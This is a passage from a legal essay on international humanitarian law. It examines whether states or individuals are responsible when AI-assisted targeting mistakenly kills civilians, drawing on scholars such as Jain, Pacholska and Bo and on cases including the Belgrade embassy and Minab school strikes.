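Jain also thinks it is often fairer. States decided how much guilt a war crime requires when they wrote the Rome Statute, and these soldiers do not meet that standard. He expects most of the remaining attacks to result from poor training, flawed software or an army's misreading of the law, which convicting one soldier would not fix.

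Jain gives the example of the American strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. The attackers had misidentified the building, and the checks in the targeting process did not catch the error. The ICTY's prosecutor had a committee review the campaign. The committee considered, among other things, whether credible information tended to show that individuals had committed crimes within the tribunal's jurisdiction. In Jain's reading of its report, the committee thought the strike breached the rule of distinction but that it would be wrong to hold the pilots or senior commanders criminally responsible for a failure of the system. The committee recommended no criminal investigation into any part of the campaign, and according to Amnesty International, the prosecutor told the UN Security Council on 2 June 2000 that she had accepted this advice.

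The United States later paid compensation to China and to the victims' families, so a state can provide a remedy even when nobody stands trial. But China is a permanent member of the Security Council and had far more influence than most victims do. Civilians from a weaker country often depend on their own government to pursue a claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

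Jain makes a similar argument about drones. In the early debate, critics alleged breaches of IHL and asked whether courts could hold anyone criminally responsible. In 2021, he wrote that no significant prosecutions had followed. Lawyers had instead argued about how IHL applied to drone strikes, and had slowly and incompletely reconciled the practice with the law. He thought this was a better way to settle disagreements about a new form of warfare than putting individual soldiers on trial.

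His later thesis gives reason to doubt that this process protects civilians, because lawyers can also reinterpret the law to suit the armies.

Some of the remaining cases involve individual wrongdoing. The officer who was 60% sure made a choice, even if her army or its software was also at fault. Jain admits that the ICC may be unable to convict some people like her, and that the Statute's threshold is a political choice. She may therefore deserve punishment even if her conduct falls below that threshold.

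### What prosecutions do to the rules

Jain also favours belligerent responsibility because of the effect of war crimes trials on IHL, an argument he and Gaeta developed in *The individualization of IHL rules through criminalization for war crimes* (2024). As he summarised it in 2021, the emphasis on individual guilt draws attention away from rules that are not suited to prosecution and often leads people to misinterpret IHL.

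The Lieber Institute's *The Shadow of Success* describes how the test for criminal conviction can weaken IHL's protection of civilians. IHL forbids an attack when there is doubt about whether the target is civilian, but to convict someone, a prosecutor must prove knowledge and intent to a very high standard. If military lawyers use the criminal test to decide what IHL allows, they come close to reversing the rule, because soldiers may then attack unless they are almost certain that the target is civilian. An army could similarly defend unreliable targeting software by pointing out that no court would convict the people who use it. That defence fails under Jain's distinction between individual and belligerent responsibility, because a belligerent can be responsible even when no individual can be convicted.

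More recent writers are more willing to change the criminal law. Coco agrees that a court can infer intent when a user is virtually certain of the result, but he expects problems of proof to prevent many prosecutions. He suggests that it may be worth lowering the mental threshold, and discusses negligence as one option. He also discusses Christine Carpenter's proposal to impose strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, for "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks.

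Both options could make soldiers criminals because of mistakes by programmers or superiors, an unfairness that worries Jain. Accepting recklessness would be a smaller change that would allow courts to convict the officer who was 60% sure without punishing soldiers who were unaware of the risk.

Zamani also discusses "advance control directives", in which commanders record their legal and operational intentions before using a system. He warns that the system may misinterpret or override them, so they cannot replace human supervision. But they would suit Jain's approach well if they also recorded the test results and warnings the commander had seen, because a court would then have better evidence of what the commander must have known.

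## When a mistaken attack breaks the law

Where no court could convict a soldier, Jain would hold the state responsible. But a state is responsible only if it has broken the law, and a state that attacks civilians by mistake may not have done so. Jain addressed this problem in his article for the 2023 special issue of the Journal of International Criminal Justice, announced on his Graduate Institute profile as "Autonomous Military Capabilities, Errors and Responsibility Under IHL". According to Gaeta and Bo, who edited the issue, he argued that a state does not violate the ban on attacking civilians if the attack results from an honest and reasonable mistake.

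These are mistakes about what the target is. When a commander mistakes a family's home for an arms depot and fires a missile at it, the home is the target, and the rule of distinction is at stake. Lawyers ask whether the commander should have expected excessive harm in a different case, where a missile hits a real depot and also kills people next door.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, found that scholars had given such mistakes surprisingly little attention. She suggests this may be because real cases usually depend on whether the attackers took feasible precautions, such as checking the target. If they did not, lawyers commonly treat the attack as a breach of both duties, as happened after the American air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The legal consequences are much less clear when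 the attackers took every feasible precaution and were still wrong.

### Two readings of the ban

On the traditional reading, the ban on attacking civilians is an obligation of result, so a state must guarantee that its forces do not attack civilians. An obligation of means would require only its best efforts. Unless one of the ban's exceptions applies, an attack on civilians breaks the ban even if the attackers acted in good faith.

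On Jain's reading, whether a mistaken attack breaks the law depends on what the attackers believed and why. A mistake is honest if they believed they were attacking a military objective. It is reasonable if a reasonable commander with the same information and time could have made it. Jain had already taken this position in a footnote to his chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, where he wrote that rules such as distinction "tolerate the possibility of an erroneous attack on civilians". He added that deliberate, reckless and negligent attacks are all breaches.

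Under both readings, therefore, a state breaks IHL if its soldier attacks a house after sincerely but carelessly mistaking it for a depot. The readings differ only on whether the state also breaks IHL when the soldier was careful but still mistaken.

### A house marked as an arms depot

Suppose an army uses software that studies aerial photographs and intercepted messages and marks buildings for attack. It marks a village house as an arms depot, and a commander orders an air strike. There were no weapons in the house, and the strike kills the family living there. (The example is not Jain's.)

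In the version most favourable to the army, the developers tested the software in similar villages, and only one in 200 of the "depots" it marked was not a depot. The commander has two days. She sends a drone to watch the house, and it films men carrying in long crates at night, which in fact hold irrigation pipes. An intelligence officer examines the film and also concludes that the house is a depot. The commander's mistake is honest and probably reasonable. On Jain's reading, the state has not broken the rule of distinction. On the traditional reading, it has, and it owes reparation for the deaths.

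If the commander has the same two days but orders the strike without checking anything, she breaches the law on both readings, even if she is just as sincere. A reasonable commander would have used the time, and IHL requires her to do everything feasible to verify a target. If rockets from the village are already landing on her base and she has three minutes, she can check much less, and it may be reasonable to rely on well-tested software. An army should not be able to use lack of time as an excuse if it created the hurry itself, for example by letting the software produce targets faster than its staff could examine them.

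If the developers tested the software only in desert towns, its error rate there is a poor guide to its error rate in a farming village, and a commander who knows this has to check more. If they also warned her in writing that it confuses grain stores with depots and she ignores the warning, her mistake is unreasonable even if she believes the label. If the warning persuades her that the house is probably civilian and she attacks anyway, she has not made an honest mistake. She also could not rely on a label that the software rates as only 60% likely to be right, because IHL forbids the attack while such doubt remains.

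Jain's test is harder to apply if the developers sent the warning to headquarters and nobody passed it on. The commander has acted reasonably even though the army has not. If the test covers only what she knew, a state could avoid responsibility by keeping its commanders badly informed. Jain's emphasis on institutional failures suggests a wider test, under which a court could ask what a reasonable commander would have known if the army had passed on its warnings. The traditional reading avoids this difficulty because the state is responsible whoever had the warning.

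Pacholska gives an example of how autonomy can affect whether a mistaken attack breaks the law. Villagers fleeing enemy fighters after dark approach a military base, carrying machetes for protection. The base's defensive system classes them as a threat, and they do not heed its lights and audio warnings. In one variant, the commander asks human sentries to look, they confirm that the group seems hostile, and he authorises fire. Pacholska thinks there is no breach if he could not feasibly have done more. In the other variant, a fully autonomous system fires without asking anyone. She finds a breach in this case because a human check was feasible and nobody made one.

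### The practice Jain relies on

In the 2021 footnote, Jain cites the US Law of War Manual, a 2018 United Nations report on Yemen, a 2004 award of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission and the review of NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. The manual gives the position of one state, which has a strong interest in giving its own forces latitude. The experts who wrote the Yemen report could not make binding rulings. Jain reads the NATO review as finding that the Belgrade embassy strike broke the law. The review's treatment of the strike fits his view that unreasonable mistakes are unlawful, but it fits the traditional reading equally well.

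The Claims Commission is the most useful authority because very few bodies have had the power to decide whether a state is responsible for breaches of IHL. Pacholska relies on a later award, from 2005. The Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property in Ethiopia, but found that the evidence did not suggest "an intention by Eritrea to target Ethiopian civilians or other unlawful conduct". Shelling can destroy houses near a military target without anyone aiming at them, so the finding shows only that damage alone does not prove a breach, which is not enough to support Jain's argument.

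Pacholska also cites a 2017 ruling on British arms exports to Saudi Arabia, in which the High Court in London said that the principle of distinction prohibits "intentional attacks against civilians". She admits that the remark may not have been necessary to the decision. Taken literally, the remark would also permit more than Jain does, because careless mistakes are not intentional either. She finds that Israel, New Zealand and the United States read some intent into the rule, and sees no clear contrary practice.

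Some scholars also infer that the law permits mistaken attacks because states often pay the victims without admitting liability. Pacholska rejects this inference. States pay on the same basis after obvious violations, so the payments are not evidence either way. Still, she considers it "defensible" that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach. The evidence hardly supports a stronger claim, since a few rulings and the stated positions of three governments are weak evidence for a rule that binds every state.

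### The editors' objections

Gaeta and Bo explain in their introduction to the issue why they are not fully convinced by Jain's thesis. They say the wording of the ban makes no allowance for mistakes. Apart from its express exceptions, they would interpret the ban broadly, because the rules on the conduct of hostilities aim to give victims of war the greatest possible protection. They also point out that error is not among the circumstances that the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility list as excusing a state's conduct.

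Jain could answer the point about excuses fairly easily, although the editors' summary does not attribute this reply to him. A state needs an excuse only if it has done something the law forbids. Jain's claim is about what the ban forbids, so if a reasonable mistake falls outside the ban, a state that makes one needs no excuse.

The wording is a greater problem for him, because the "object" of an attack could equally mean what a commander is aiming at or what she actually attacks. He could use the first meaning to say that a commander who believes she is attacking a depot has not made civilians the object of her attack. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, supports a reading similar to the second for the corresponding crimes. The Elements of Crimes, which the ICC uses to interpret its Statute, treat "directing an attack" and the civilian status of its object as separate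 requirements, which would make little sense if "directing" already meant aiming at civilians.

Pacholska reports a related argument that the First Additional Protocol requires a grave breach to be "wilful" but includes no such word in the basic ban, which suggests that the ban does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Jain's reading can explain part of this difference, because a careless attack would violate the ban without being wilful. But nearly every unreasonable mistake involves a failure to take some feasible precaution, which IHL already forbids. On his reading, the ban would therefore add very little apart from prohibiting deliberate attacks, whereas on the traditional reading it still protects civilians after careful precautions have failed.

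The old maxim that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, which Pacholska cites, supports Jain's reading. Even the most careful army will sometimes misidentify a target. Still, an army usually chooses whether to attack, and under the traditional reading it is liable if it chooses wrongly. The family in the example would then have a claim to reparation, whereas on Jain's reading they would depend on the state's generosity.

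Jain's reading also relies heavily on the standard of the reasonable commander. In 2021 he called the idea of a reasonable person "very contingent" and quoted the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that judges often project their own moral views onto it. If judges base reasonableness on what armies usually do, the test will lead them to defer to military practice, which Jain criticises in his thesis.

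### Whose act is an unintended strike?

Gaeta argues that a strike by an autonomous weapon is a human act even when it hits something the user did not intend. The war crimes in question consist of directing, making or launching an attack, and the person who uses the weapon does this even if an algorithm selects the target. A system failure matters when a court considers the user's state of mind, just as a malfunction in an ordinary missile would.

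Gaeta reaches the same conclusion about states. Bérénice Boutin, another international lawyer, had argued that a state is responsible only if human conduct caused the breach, and that this link is too weak when no one can intervene in a weapon's operation. Boutin proposed to treat such weapons as acting under the state's direction and control. Gaeta considers this unnecessary because a state can act only through people, and the law attributes to it whatever its armed forces do in that role, regardless of what physically caused the breach. The First Additional Protocol also makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

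Pacholska agrees that the commander's decision to use the weapon is enough to make the state responsible. But for future systems that could change their own rules of operation, she suggests attributing the weapon's conduct directly to the state, as if the weapon were a state agent. Otherwise, a commander might face disciplinary or criminal charges because a thoroughly tested weapon malfunctioned.

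A reader could accept everything Gaeta says about attribution and still agree with Jain, because a state could admit that a strike was its own act and maintain that it was a reasonable mistake. This defence would weaken the protection Gaeta wants, because she fears that states will blame software that nobody can explain or predict. A state can more easily claim that no reasonable commander could have foreseen a system's error when the system is poorly understood.

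Jain's reading can deal with this if courts apply the test to the decision to use the system. Pacholska endorses the view that people who cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets cannot meet their obligations under the principle of distinction. On that view, a commander would act unreasonably by releasing an unpredictable weapon among civilians.

The traditional reading leaves states one narrow excuse, force majeure, which applies when an unforeseen event beyond a state's control makes it impossible to comply. Gaeta doubts that a state could easily meet these conditions after an autonomous weapon's error. Pacholska writes that lawyers usually accept the excuse for a simple mechanical malfunction, but leaves open whether false intelligence from an AI system is a technical error or a mistake of fact. On Jain's reading, this classification could decide the case, because the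 requirement that a mistake be reasonable may not apply to a malfunction.

### Bo and Heller on inevitable mistakes

Critics often object that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell civilians from lawful targets. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that these critics misunderstand the principle of distinction and define the weapons too broadly. Jain's reading would support that argument, since a rule that tolerates reasonable mistakes does not require perfect weapons.

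Kevin Jon Heller (2023) defends autonomous weapons by comparing them with human soldiers. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he mistakes it for an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. In Heller's view, a lack of accountability for autonomous weapons matters only if it is greater than the lack that already exists with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets.

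Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects the comparison between human and machine errors. There are no good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, and a machine's accuracy in tests may not carry over to a new battlefield. More importantly, people and software now select targets together, so their errors are hard to separate. One person labels the training data, another may decide that frequent changes of phone number suggest that someone is a fighter, and an operator approves the result. Bo cites a report on Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, in which a source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

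Bo doubts that such errors are inevitable and thinks that calling them mistakes can hide failures of the whole system. She draws on *“Mistakes” In War*, in which Hathaway and Khan (2024) found significant evidence that some mistakes are criminal and argue that states, too, have a legal responsibility to prevent certain mistakes. In a passage Bo quotes, they describe how the analyst can blame the commander and the commander can blame the intelligence, until everyone believes somebody else was at fault.

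Bo wants criminal law to adapt. She expects courts to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to risks that users could foresee, but warns against blaming whoever was nearest to the machine, as investigators have sometimes done with the pilots of automated aircraft. Her account creates a difficulty for Jain's test, because everyone in the chain may act reasonably on the information they receive. A court that examined them one at a time might then find only reasonable mistakes and no breach, even if the army as a whole had been careless.

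### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Micah Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article based on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. It also reports that Pentagon investigators found flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts as well as too much reliance on AI, so its headline is misleading about the cause.

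A Chinese summary of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), says that American intelligence had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven, Palantir's intelligence platform, to flag outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Nothing in these reports suggests that an autonomous weapon chose the target.

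On the traditional reading, the strike broke the rule of distinction if the school was the target and nobody was using it for military purposes. The reported mistake seems honest, so on Jain's reading the outcome depends on whether it was also reasonable. (This application of his test is not Jain's.) An officer who saw only the old database entry may have had no particular reason to doubt it. But planners preparing for the first day of a war probably had time to look at a recent image, and the American military already had the correct information. If the test covers the institution as well as the officer, Jain's reading also points to a breach.

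The victims' families would find it much harder to prove that the mistake was unreasonable than to prove what the traditional reading requires. Photographs and witnesses can show that the building was a school, but the families would also need to know who had seen which images and how long the planners had to check them. In July, Egypt Independent's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had for months held off ordering the standard intelligence review. That same month, members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In September the internal review was still unreleased, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.
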